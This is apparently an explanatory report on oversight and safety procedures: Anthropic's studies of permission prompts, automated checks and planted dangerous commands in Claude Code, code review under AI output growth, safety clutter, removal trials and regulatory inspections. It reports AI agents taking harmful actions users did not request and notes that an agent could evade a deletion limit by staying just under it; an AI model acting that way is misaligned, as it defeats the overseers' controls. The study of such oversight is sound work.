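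A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose two requests in every 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those two and approve 99.8%. A reviewer who rejected 30 requests at random would approve fewer, 97%, but would have only a 3% chance of stopping each dangerous one.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. People may think harder about plans, but a user can also reject a plan because she would prefer a different design, whereas most individual commands give her nothing to object to. She can also see from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve, which she often can't from a single command.

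To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This resembles clinical alert fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest all along.

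The testers were working in an artificial environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. They knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know that the evaluation concerned dangerous commands. Engineers protecting their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%, but how much better is unknown. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check it had built.

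That check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers and the check together would have stopped 943, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. In this test, also asking a person to approve every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

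The check does less well on harder cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic said then that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Records of real sessions support the result of the test with planted commands, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. An AI model also graded the harm. The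 percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Experienced users give Claude Code full automatic approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, users did so more than 40% of the time. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of the agent's work steps.

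Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, so fewer manual approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight.

But the figures don't show that experienced users oversee the agent better. Part of the rise in interruptions may come from the change of mode, since a user who is asked to approve each step can refuse one at the prompt, but a user who isn't asked has to interrupt. People who use a tool 750 times also differ from those who give up after ten sessions. Experienced users may interrupt because they have thought of a better design, not because they have seen a danger. To know whether they catch more harmful actions than beginners do, Anthropic would have to plant some in both groups' sessions, or check who had stopped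 the harmful actions it found later.

### When output doubles and review doesn't

Software companies have long required a second engineer to review code changes before they go live, so their records show what happens to an existing approval step when AI speeds up the work being reviewed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer proposed and the company accepted.

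The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer proposed 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
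|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. People were therefore reviewing at least as much in total, but they couldn't keep up, and the company sent the rest to machines. If the share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% in early 2025 to 32% a year later, while the total tripled, the number without human review grew roughly ninefold.

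Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments after the target was introduced, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. The number of changes appears to have reduced review more than misplaced trust in any one change did.

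*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For pull requests that did, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a minority of very prolific AI users accounted for it.

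At the company that He and colleagues studied, the loss of human review had no visible effect on quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have achieved little, so the company could drop it safely, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. These results rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline, because developers reverse a change only when somebody has noticed the problem, and the measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

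The company set a target for merged changes but no minimum for review. Managers tracking that target would have seen output double without learning that no person now reviewed a third of the changes. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. If coverage were the only review target, reviewers could meet it by ticking boxes, as with Ontario's surgical checklist.

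### Approving every action or stepping in

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for a human overseer. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) instead divide the oversight of agents into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering.

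The advantage of approving each action is that nothing happens until someone agrees. With monitoring, the agent carries on, so a fault can spread until somebody notices it. Suppose the software team's agent is moving 1,000 customer records a minute into the wrong fields, and the engineer checks its progress every ten minutes. She may find up to 10,000 damaged records, which is much more serious if there is no backup. If the agent is emailing customers instead, she can't recall the messages.

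Monitoring suits work whose mistakes show up only across many steps. Each of fifty requests to widen an agent's permissions may look reasonable on its own, while someone reading the whole session would see that the agent can now reach the payroll system. Monitoring also spares the overseer from answering hundreds of trivial prompts. But Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and an engineer who relies on an alarm to tell her when to look can make errors of omission, missing problems the alarm doesn't flag. Monitoring therefore needs good alarms and a stop button that works faster than the damage spreads.

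A team can require approval only for actions it can't undo. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible. If so, the reviewer would have far fewer requests to read and more time for each. But irreversible actions can be hard to recognise in advance. For example, deleting a file is reversible if last night's backup worked, but the person approving the deletion may not know whether it did.

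## What workers report and what happened when procedures were removed

People who fill in forms and approve requests know how long this takes and how often they do it without thinking. Researchers have asked construction staff and seafarers which safety procedures are clutter. A few organisations have also dropped some procedures, which tests more directly whether those procedures were useful.

### What workers call clutter

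Researchers at RMIT University in Melbourne interviewed contractors, clients, trade unions and regulators in Australian construction about what safety clutter is, where it comes from and how to reduce it. RMIT's *New Findings from SHINe* reports that it builds up through dealings between organisations. In *What is safety clutter, really?*, Lingard writes that clients put safety requirements into their contracts, and that auditors and certification schemes add others that overlap or conflict. Contractors then write more documents to defend themselves against prosecution. Some interviewees thought companies had workers sign long, complicated method statements to make the workers easier to blame after an accident.

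Everyone agreed that clutter was a problem, including the regulators and clients who ask for much of the paperwork. But a contractor can't drop a form that its client demands. A company selling an AI agent has the same difficulty if every customer sends its own security questionnaire.

For *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three seven-hour discussions with 29 experienced construction safety professionals in North America. One researcher also spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites with 26 people, mostly supervisors and crew leaders, asking what each safety activity was for and which parts felt unnecessary. One supervisor described a crew that was warned about heat in three meetings on the same day for the same task.

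Raheemy and colleagues distinguish conditional clutter, which better design or timing could make useful, from pure clutter, such as wrong or obsolete instructions. The heat briefings are conditional clutter because the crew needs to hear the warning once. A manager who abolished all three would also remove the warning they need. The researchers did not test whether any of the activities prevented injuries, and they say more evidence is needed to link clutter to serious injuries.

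Gardner, a ship's master, surveyed seafarers for her undergraduate dissertation, *When sea safety becomes unsafe* (2021). She calls the survey small, and her percentages are consistent with 56 respondents. Large majorities supported some procedures: almost 95% found it useful to familiarise new crew with the ship, 87.5% favoured risk assessments that involve the people doing the job, and 84% favoured standard operating procedures. Respondents objected to duplicated paperwork, unrealistic procedures, maintenance plans that didn't fit their ship, and safety bonuses that discourage crews from reporting accidents.

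Some respondents also described pressure to falsify records. Gardner cites a separate 2019 survey by the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions, in which 46% of seafarers thought incorrect paperwork was the most likely reason a seafarer would face criminal charges. Seafarers who believe this have a strong motive to make the record look right, regardless of what happened on the ship.

### What staff can't see from their own work

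Staff are good judges of how much time a procedure takes, whether it repeats another one and whether colleagues take it seriously, but they are much less reliable judges of whether it prevents a rare disaster. Suppose a sailor checks a valve 250 times a year, and one check in 10,000 prevents a serious fire. She will probably never prevent one in a 20-year career, but a fleet with 1,000 such sailors would prevent about 25 fires a year. A single crew could not discover this without the whole fleet's records.

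Staff may also overrate a procedure. The seafarers' support for familiarisation tours is a good reason to keep them, but it doesn't show how many accidents the tours prevent.

### Why people overlook removal

Fear of blame partly explains why organisations seldom remove procedures, but people may also not think of removing them. Adams, Converse and colleagues tested this in eight experiments in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021). In a related Lego task, participants had to steady a roof that rested on a single block on top of a wide pillar. They could add blocks for support, or remove the single block so that the roof sat directly on the pillar.

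The researchers told one group only that each added piece would cost 10 cents, and 40 of its 98 members removed the block. They told another group that removing pieces was free as well, and 60 of 99 removed it, as Science News Explores' *Most people will add something* reports. Participants could have worked out the solution without the reminder, but it made them think of removal. In the eight experiments, participants were also more likely to miss a better solution that involved removing something if they had only one attempt or had other demands on their attention. A manager writing an incident report the day after a failure often works under similar conditions.

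Later studies have found the same tendency, though not always as strongly. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, gave a grid puzzle and a text-editing task to more than 1,300 people and to two older language models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. People tended to add, and the models showed a stronger tendency to do so. A company that asks a language model to improve its safety procedures may therefore get a longer list, although newer models may behave differently.

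Adams and colleagues suggest that this habit may be one reason for institutional red tape, but they didn't study institutions. They also chose tasks in which removal was a good solution. A participant could see that the Lego roof would stay up without the block, whereas a manager often can't see which procedures are needed. The experiments are a good reason to put "Which existing step could we drop?" on an incident form, but they don't show that a step should usually be dropped.

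### Supermarkets that dropped their safety paperwork

Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, tried removing safety procedures in a 12-month trial with Griffith University. *The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) describes three groups of ten stores in Queensland. One group carried on as usual. The second dropped every safety procedure that the law didn't require. The third did the same, but its managers also attended three workshops on a different approach to safety and had help managing the change.

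The main item dropped was the "safety pack", a monthly set of checklists, team activities and legal requirements such as fire evacuation. Stores could choose which optional parts to keep, and 19 of the 20 stopped using the pack. The researchers collected 546 staff surveys and 270 observations, and compared each group's injuries with its injuries the year before.

Injuries that kept someone off work fell significantly in the stores with workshops, and the effect was large by the usual statistical conventions (d = 0.86, p = 0.03). Oberg reports no such fall in the stores that only dropped procedures. If the paperwork had been causing injuries, those stores should have improved too. No group had the workshops and kept the safety pack, so the trial can't show whether removing it contributed to the fall.

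Oberg considers other explanations. Stores might have improved because researchers were paying attention to them, but she says all three groups took part in the same research activities. This only partly answers the objection, since the workshops gave one group extra attention. Managers might also have left more injuries unreported, though the researchers noticed no sign of this. Oberg doesn't say how the researchers assigned stores to groups, so the groups may have differed from the start. She concludes that the programme probably caused the fall but that the trial can't prove it. Woolworths funded her scholarship, and one of her supervisors was Dekker, a prominent critic of safety bureaucracy.

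Managers in both trial groups said they spent less time chasing signatures and more time talking to staff about safety. They also thought head office responded faster to their requests for repairs and equipment. One store identified its box cutters as dangerous and was able to try different knives.

Faster repairs might have prevented injuries whether or not the paperwork stayed. In one case, staff found a leaking produce cabinet and followed the reporting procedure, reporting it on a Friday and again on Sunday and Monday. They tried to contain the water, but a customer slipped on Monday night, and no technician came until Tuesday.

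### Why a year without disaster proves little

The Woolworths trial measured injuries common enough to change visibly in a year, but it could not have detected a change in deaths. AAP's *Woolworths to cut bonuses for managers after deaths* reports that Brad Banducci, then the company's chief executive, told shareholders he could remember only two deaths in his ten years there. If the company had about 1,000 stores, each store would average one death every 5,000 years. The expected number of deaths during the trial in the 20 stores that dropped procedures would then be 0.004. Even if dropping the procedures made a death ten times as likely, the chance of seeing no deaths would be 96%.

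Under the statistical rule of three, if an event never happens in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 20 store-years without a death, the limit is 3/20, or about one death per store every seven years, which is 750 times the normal rate in this example. A year without deaths is therefore consistent with almost any increase in the death rate that anyone would have feared.

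The same is true of a safeguard against an AI agent destroying a company's only backup. If the company removes the safeguard and the backup survives the next six months, it has learned little, because the backup would probably have survived anyway. To learn more, the company has to measure something that happens often enough to be counted and that would change after the removal if the safeguard mattered.

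### Record-keeping in Hawaii's hospitals

In October 2017, a hospital group in Hawaii asked all its employees to nominate anything in its electronic patient records that was badly designed, unnecessary or "just plain stupid". *Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff* (Ashton, 2018) reports 188 requests from nurses and doctors in roughly the first year. The hospitals had completed 87 of them and judged 26 impossible, and the rest were under way or waiting.

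Some nominations exposed plain mistakes. A nurse who looked after teenagers had to skip a question about the umbilical cord, because nobody had set the question to disappear after a newborn's first 30 days. Another item was a box for nurses and their assistants to click every hour to confirm they had visited their patients. Each click took 24 seconds, which added up to about 1,700 hours a month across four hospitals. Staff clicked by rote, and the record didn't always match the care they had given, so managers removed the box.

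Managers looked into staff complaints before deciding whether to remove a procedure. One doctor complained that the emergency department printed a summary of each visit and then scanned it back in. He hadn't noticed that the patient signed the printed copy. Before dropping the step, the managers asked their lawyers and other health systems whether the signature was worth having. When nurses objected to repeated full-body assessments, the managers looked for published standards, then kept the frequency on some wards and reduced it on others.

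The programme shows that staff can find a great deal of wasted time when someone who can change the system asks them. It doesn't show that patients were as safe afterwards, because Ashton reports no figures on harm. That hardly matters for the umbilical cord question, but it matters more for the on-screen warnings. The hospitals removed ten of the twelve warnings that doctors saw most often because doctors were ignoring them. The dangers may still be real, and the hospitals may need to warn doctors in some other way.

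### Fewer warnings in Dutch intensive care

A Dutch trial measured how dangerous prescribing changed when hospitals kept only the important warnings. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors in intensive care dismiss about 90% of warnings about drug combinations, and that 84% of those dismissals seem appropriate. So doctors dismiss about 14 in every 100 warnings when they probably shouldn't.

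Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) set out their plan in advance in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists would first decide which drug combinations mattered for patients already under constant observation. Nine intensive care units would then switch to a shorter list of warnings based on those decisions, one unit each month in random order. Warnings the panel had not assessed would stay on.

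*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reported results for 9,887 patients. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations with the shorter list (margin of error 5% to 18%). Removing minor warnings may have helped doctors act on the serious ones, as research on alert fatigue would predict.

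However, only five of the nine units already had such warnings. The other four had none before they got the short list, so the trial added a procedure there. All nine also received training and reports comparing their prescribing with that of other units. The 12% is therefore the combined effect of removing poor warnings, adding good ones, and providing training and feedback. The trial's main outcome was dangerous prescribing, which doesn't always injure a patient, but the later review says that patients also spent less time in intensive care and that doctors monitored the risky combinations better.

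### How to test a removal

Suppose a company's software teams require a second engineer to approve every change their AI agents make, and the engineers say this is a waste of time. Before removing the step, the company should name the failure it is meant to prevent, such as the first reviewer missing a change that deletes customer records. If nobody can name one, the company should look up when and why it introduced the step.

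The company could then pick ten teams at random to drop the second sign-off for six months while the other ten keep it. It would plant harmless copies of dangerous changes in all twenty teams' work and count how many each group stopped, how many changes each wrongly blocked, and how many hours each spent. Without planted changes, the company would have to wait for real disasters, which might take decades.

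The company also has to decide beforehand how much worse the results may get. Suppose it would accept a drop of up to five percentage points in the share of planted changes that are stopped. If both groups really stop 90%, about 450 planted changes in each group would give the company an 80% chance of ruling out a bigger drop, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. That is fewer than two a week for each team. The company would need more if some teams review much better than others, and it couldn't test for a much smaller drop this way without giving its reviewers an overwhelming number of planted changes.

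Managers should set a date for the decision and say what they will do if the results are unclear. Otherwise a temporary removal can become permanent because nobody checks the figures, or a useless step can return because someone feels nervous. If the results are unclear, the company can drop a step that guards against misspelt labels, but it should restore one that guards the only copy of a hospital's records. It should also end the trial early if a real change of the kind it named gets through in the teams without the second sign-off.

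Six months may be too short if people keep the habits a procedure taught them. An engineer who has answered questions about backups for three years will probably keep checking them after the form is gone, while someone who joins later may never start. The company could separately measure how well new engineers catch the planted changes, and repeat the test a year after the removal.

Some failures are too dangerous or too poorly understood to simulate, so a removal test can't show whether a safeguard against them works. The company can still reduce the work the safeguard requires, for example by filling in the form automatically from the agent's logs, while keeping the part that stops the agent.

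## Statistical studies of regulation and inspection

A company that drops a sign-off for six months will probably see no disaster, whether or not the sign-off helped prevent one. But governments regulate thousands of workplaces for decades, so researchers can count enough injuries, toxic releases and bank failures to make comparisons. Their studies bear on three complaints about red tape that people often confuse: rules cost money, take attention from other work, and fail to reduce harm. Any one can be true without the others. For example, a rule requiring guards on saws costs factories money but may still prevent injuries.

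### What accumulated rules cost

A 2016 working paper by the economists Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto gives the best-known estimate of the economic cost of accumulated rules. They used a database that counts restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in US federal regulations and matches them to the industries they affect. They followed 22 industries from 1977 to 2012 and fitted a model in which new restrictions change how much firms invest in improving their products and methods. Lost investment also slows later growth, so small losses compound. They estimated that accumulated rules had slowed American growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. They concluded that the economy would have been about a quarter larger by 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level.

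An estimate this large depends heavily on the model and on what the word count measures. A ban on a poisonous fuel additive and a rule about the size of a label count equally if each contains three "musts". Industries in trouble may also attract new rules, as banks do after a crisis, and researchers may then blame the rules for slow growth that the trouble caused. The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, saw "conceptual and methodological hurdles" in such top-down studies. The Service was discussing an earlier estimate for a manufacturers' association, but that estimate also used an index of regulation as a proxy for the cost of regulation.

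Even a perfect estimate of lost output wouldn't show whether the rules worked, because output doesn't include the deaths and illnesses that a rule prevents. Coffey and his colleagues' work therefore supports the complaint about money but doesn't address the complaint about harm.

In their 2018 book *Administrative Burden*, the public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan describe three kinds of burden that procedures place on ordinary people. Learning costs include finding out whether one qualifies for a benefit, compliance costs include collecting documents and attending interviews, and psychological costs include stress and stigma. These burdens can keep eligible people from getting help, and politicians sometimes impose them on purpose to shrink a programme without openly cutting it.

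Governments can also take on the burden themselves. The US Social Security system keeps records of people's earnings, so a retiring worker doesn't have to prove what she was paid over forty years. The burden a safeguard places on people depends partly on who does the work, and an organisation can sometimes reduce it without weakening the safeguard.

### Agencies with more laws than staff

Political scientists have studied what happens to attention when agencies receive new laws without new staff. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) report in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book on overloaded agencies, that the average number of environmental policies in six countries grew by 662% between 1976 and 2020, and the number of social policies by 28.3%. Meanwhile, the resources of the agencies carrying out these policies stagnated at best. A policy count doesn't measure workload, since one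 policy may need hundreds of inspectors and another a single form. But an agency with more duties and no more people has to neglect some of them, which the researchers call policy triage.

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began enforcing the Acid Rain Program, which limited emissions from the largest and dirtiest power plants. Only six of the agency's ten regions had plants in the first phase. *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2024) used this rollout to study 4,338 sites that the EPA had inspected at least once, excluding inspections done only for the new programme.

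Before 1995, inspections followed similar trends in both groups of regions. By the third year of the programme, the probability of an inspection in the six regions had fallen by about 22.6% relative to the others. The six regions had received no noticeable extra staff, and state and local inspectors didn't make up the difference. Site visits fell the most, while document checks that officials could do from their offices rose slightly. The new duties therefore reduced the agency's first-hand access to other polluters.

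The gap between the regions closed at about the time the programme spread to the whole country. Kaplaner and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining regions then cut their inspections too. The gap would also have closed if the first six regions had recovered, which would make the loss temporary.

The study also measured inspections, not pollution. The Acid Rain Program required power plants to monitor their emissions continuously and send the data directly to the EPA, so officials could see more of what these plants were doing while they saw less of other plants. Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell steeply in the following years. The shift in attention may have been worthwhile, but the study can't show whether it was.

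Not all agencies respond to new laws by neglecting old ones. *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage* (Zink, Knill and Steinebach, 2024) drew on 140 interviews about 16 agencies in five European countries. It found little triage in seven agencies, a moderate amount in five and severe triage in four. England's Environment Agency adopted triage as official policy, telling staff to spend less effort on low-risk incidents. One officer said there would be no site visit "unless there were dead fish floating everywhere". At Italy's environmental research institute, one interviewee estimated that staff neglected about 40% of their tasks.

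Spending less time on low-risk incidents is sensible if officials can tell which ones they are, but an inspector may need to visit a river to discover that a seemingly minor incident is a serious leak. An official at the Italian institute described the same danger, saying that neglected situations "then become problems".

Interviews are a weak way to measure overload, because staff have a reason to tell researchers that their agencies need more money. To guard against this, Zink and colleagues conducted 99 of the interviews with people outside the agencies and checked official documents. They couldn't isolate the effect of budget cuts, because every agency that had cuts had also received new policies. However, some agencies were overburdened without any cuts.

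The agencies that coped best tended to have ministers who couldn't easily blame them for failures, ways to obtain more resources, and staff committed to making up for shortages. Denmark's environmental agency, for example, has formal procedures that require lawmakers to assess whether a proposed rule is feasible before they adopt it. Knill and colleagues prefer such links between lawmakers and agencies to "one in, one out" schemes, which require governments to repeal an old rule for each new one. Eighteen democracies have adopted these schemes, but outside bodies seldom enforce them. American agencies got around theirs by putting more provisions into a single rule.

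This matters for stable governance because a cap on the number of rules can keep the rulebook short while the work grows. A company could require a manager who wants another review of every AI agent to find the reviewers' hours or, failing that, name an existing task they should drop. This would still allow useful new reviews, but it would make someone responsible for the work they displace.

Greater access to information can also overload an agency. Wagner (2010), a legal scholar, argues that American regulators suffer from too much information. When an agency is writing a rule, companies and other interested parties can submit as much material as they like, and the agency has to read it. A regulator that receives an AI company's full logs would need a way to sort them.

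### Simple and complex rules for banks

Complicated rules can also take more attention to follow. Bank regulation offers an unusual test of whether the extra detail improves judgement, because regulators have used both a simple and a complex measure of the same thing.

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio instead weights each asset by its estimated risk, so a bank needs less capital for assets that seem safe. The following two banks are invented, with amounts in billions of dollars.

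| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 in highly rated mortgage securities | 100 in ordinary business loans |
| Risk weight | 20% | 100% |
| Risk-weighted assets | 20 | 100 |
| Capital | 3 | 8 |
| Leverage ratio | 3% | 8% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 15% | 8% |

A 4% loss on each bank's assets would wipe out all of Bank A's capital but only half of Bank B's, even though Bank A looks almost twice as safe by the risk-weighted ratio. That ratio is reliable only if the risk weights are accurate, and before the 2008 financial crisis many mortgage securities were much riskier than their ratings implied.

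Haldane and Madouros (2012), both at the Bank of England, compared the two measures in *The dog and the frisbee*. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee without solving equations about wind and spin, by running so that the angle at which it sees the frisbee stays roughly constant. They thought regulators had neglected such rules of thumb, and pointed out that the international Basel agreement on bank capital had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600 in its third version.

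One study of about 100 large international banks tested whether the simple leverage ratio or the risk-weighted capital ratio, both measured at the end of 2006, better distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived. The leverage ratio did better, and the risk-weighted ratio had no statistically significant relationship with failure.

Later work supports this result for large banks but not for all banks. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* analysed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, but both ratios helped to predict the failure of smaller ones. Aikman et al. also found that simple indicators often beat complex ones for large banks in the crisis. Their simulations suggest that this is because complicated models have more quantities to estimate, so they are more likely to go wrong when data are scarce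 and extreme losses are more common than usual.

Defenders of risk weights reply that banks can easily game a simple ratio. If a government bond and a speculative loan require the same capital, a bank that has reached its limit can earn more by selling the bond and making the loan. It can also move assets off its balance sheet, where a basic leverage ratio doesn't count them, as American banks did before the crisis.

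This reply also raises a doubt about Haldane and Madouros's test. Many of the banks in it faced no leverage requirement in 2006, so they had little reason to manipulate their leverage ratio, though they did have reason to manipulate the risk-weighted ratio, which regulators were already using. The leverage ratio might predict failure less well once regulators enforce it.

Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, studied how banks respond to a simple rule, the leverage requirement. In their model, banks near the limit take slightly more risk, but the extra capital they have to hold more than makes up for it. They found that data on a large sample of EU banks fitted this prediction, and estimated that a leverage requirement would significantly reduce the chance that a highly leveraged bank fails.

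The third Basel agreement uses both ratios, which Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) describe as protecting against different dangers. The risk-weighted ratio discourages banks from choosing risky assets, and the leverage ratio limits the damage if the risk weights are wrong.

A company running AI agents could combine measures in the same way. Suppose it scores each agent's actions for risk and lets low-scoring actions proceed without approval. It could also limit deletions to 500 records an hour regardless of score, so that the limit would still apply if a harmful deletion were wrongly scored as low risk. An agent or an impatient engineer could stay under the limit by deleting 499 records an hour all night, so someone would also have to check the daily total.

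### Inspections assigned at random

None of these studies shows whether regulation prevents injuries. Inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, so simple comparisons can make inspections look harmful. They can also make inspections look more effective than they are, because a factory that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one the next year even without an inspection.

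California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems by choosing some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. Given the margins of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 2% to more than 15% for injuries, and from about 8% to 40% or more for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival, although a study of this size could have missed a small effect.

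The fall in reported injuries at inspected firms is unlikely to have come just from firms discouraging workers from reporting minor injuries, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. If minor injuries went unreported, the average cost of the remaining injuries would rise. But if injuries fell by 9.4% and their total cost by 26%, the average cost per injury fell by about 18% (1 − 0.74/0.906).

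The California workplaces all belonged to single-plant firms, so the result might not hold for large companies. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied inspections that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had partly assigned at random, and found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. OSHA's inspection programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Finding a similar percentage reduction with a different agency and different workplaces makes the California result more credible.

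These figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm from lost attention. If a new duty caused OSHA to cancel 100 inspections of this kind, and the average effect held, about 240 additional serious injuries would occur over five years. The new duty would have to prevent more injuries than that to be worth adding.

The choice of which workplaces to inspect also affects how many injuries are prevented. OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. This rule is simpler to explain and doesn't require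 estimating how each workplace would respond to an inspection.

An inspection is a procedure, but unlike a new form, it doesn't give firms another rule to follow. Someone with authority visited only the inspected firms in California, although the uninspected ones had to obey the same safety rules. The study is therefore good evidence for keeping a set of rules and giving overseers more access, and it doesn't show that adding rules would have helped.

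The study doesn't isolate the effect of access, though. Inspectors can order repairs and propose fines, so a manager may fix a machine because she fears a penalty rather than because she has just learned that it is dangerous. Some of the benefit might also come from better paperwork. An agency could separate these causes by randomly assigning some firms a visit from an adviser who has no power to fine them. The study also leaves out any effect that the threat of inspection had on firms nobody visited. If those firms also became more careful, inspections prevent more injuries overall than the comparison suggests.

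### Laws that make firms plan

Governments can also require a firm to inspect itself. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied laws in 14 American states that required plants using toxic chemicals to review their production and write a plan for reducing pollution. The laws did not prescribe a technology or set an amount by which a plant had to cut its releases. They were process rules, in Hale and colleagues' terms, and the plans they required are the kind of document that critics of safety clutter distrust.

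Bennear compared more than 30,000 plants in states with and without laws that required plants to plan how to reduce pollution. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by nearly 30% more than the others, and they were more likely to change their production to create less waste. She could detect the difference for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

The early success suggests that mandatory paperwork can change what plants do. Writing the plan may have given managers access to new information, because it made them find out where their chemicals were going. They ran the plant, so they could act on what they learned, and they often had a reason to, since a plant that loses less solvent has to buy less.

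It is less clear why the effect faded. Plants in other states may have caught up. If so, the laws brought the improvement forward by some years, and a state could let its law expire. Alternatively, staff may have begun copying last year's plan and changing the date. In that case, a state could require a new plan only when a plant changes its process, so that there would be something new to find.

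The data are also a problem because the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that a 1990 federal law on pollution prevention also affected toxic releases. It also warns that when regulators get better at monitoring, reported releases may go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that studies its chemicals for a plan might discover leaks it had never counted, which would make planning look less effective than it was. Or it might find a way to estimate its releases that makes them look lower. Inspection studies that use workers' compensation costs have less of this problem, because an injured worker has a reason to make a claim.

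### Applying these findings to AI

The inspection studies show that outsiders with authority can reduce harm without any change in the rules. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect from inspecting AI systems, but the 9% figure doesn't apply to them. The dangers in factories, like those that surgical checklists address, are better known than the dangers of new AI agents. An inspector of AI agents may not recognise a dangerous permission, or developers may replace the model before her report is ready.

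Self-planning may also work less well for AI than for chemical plants. A chemical plant saves money by wasting less, but an AI company may gain nothing by discovering that its model harms people who aren't its customers. A software team whose agent's mistakes damage its own database would have a good reason to write an honest plan, at least the first time, and to review it whenever the agent receives a new tool.

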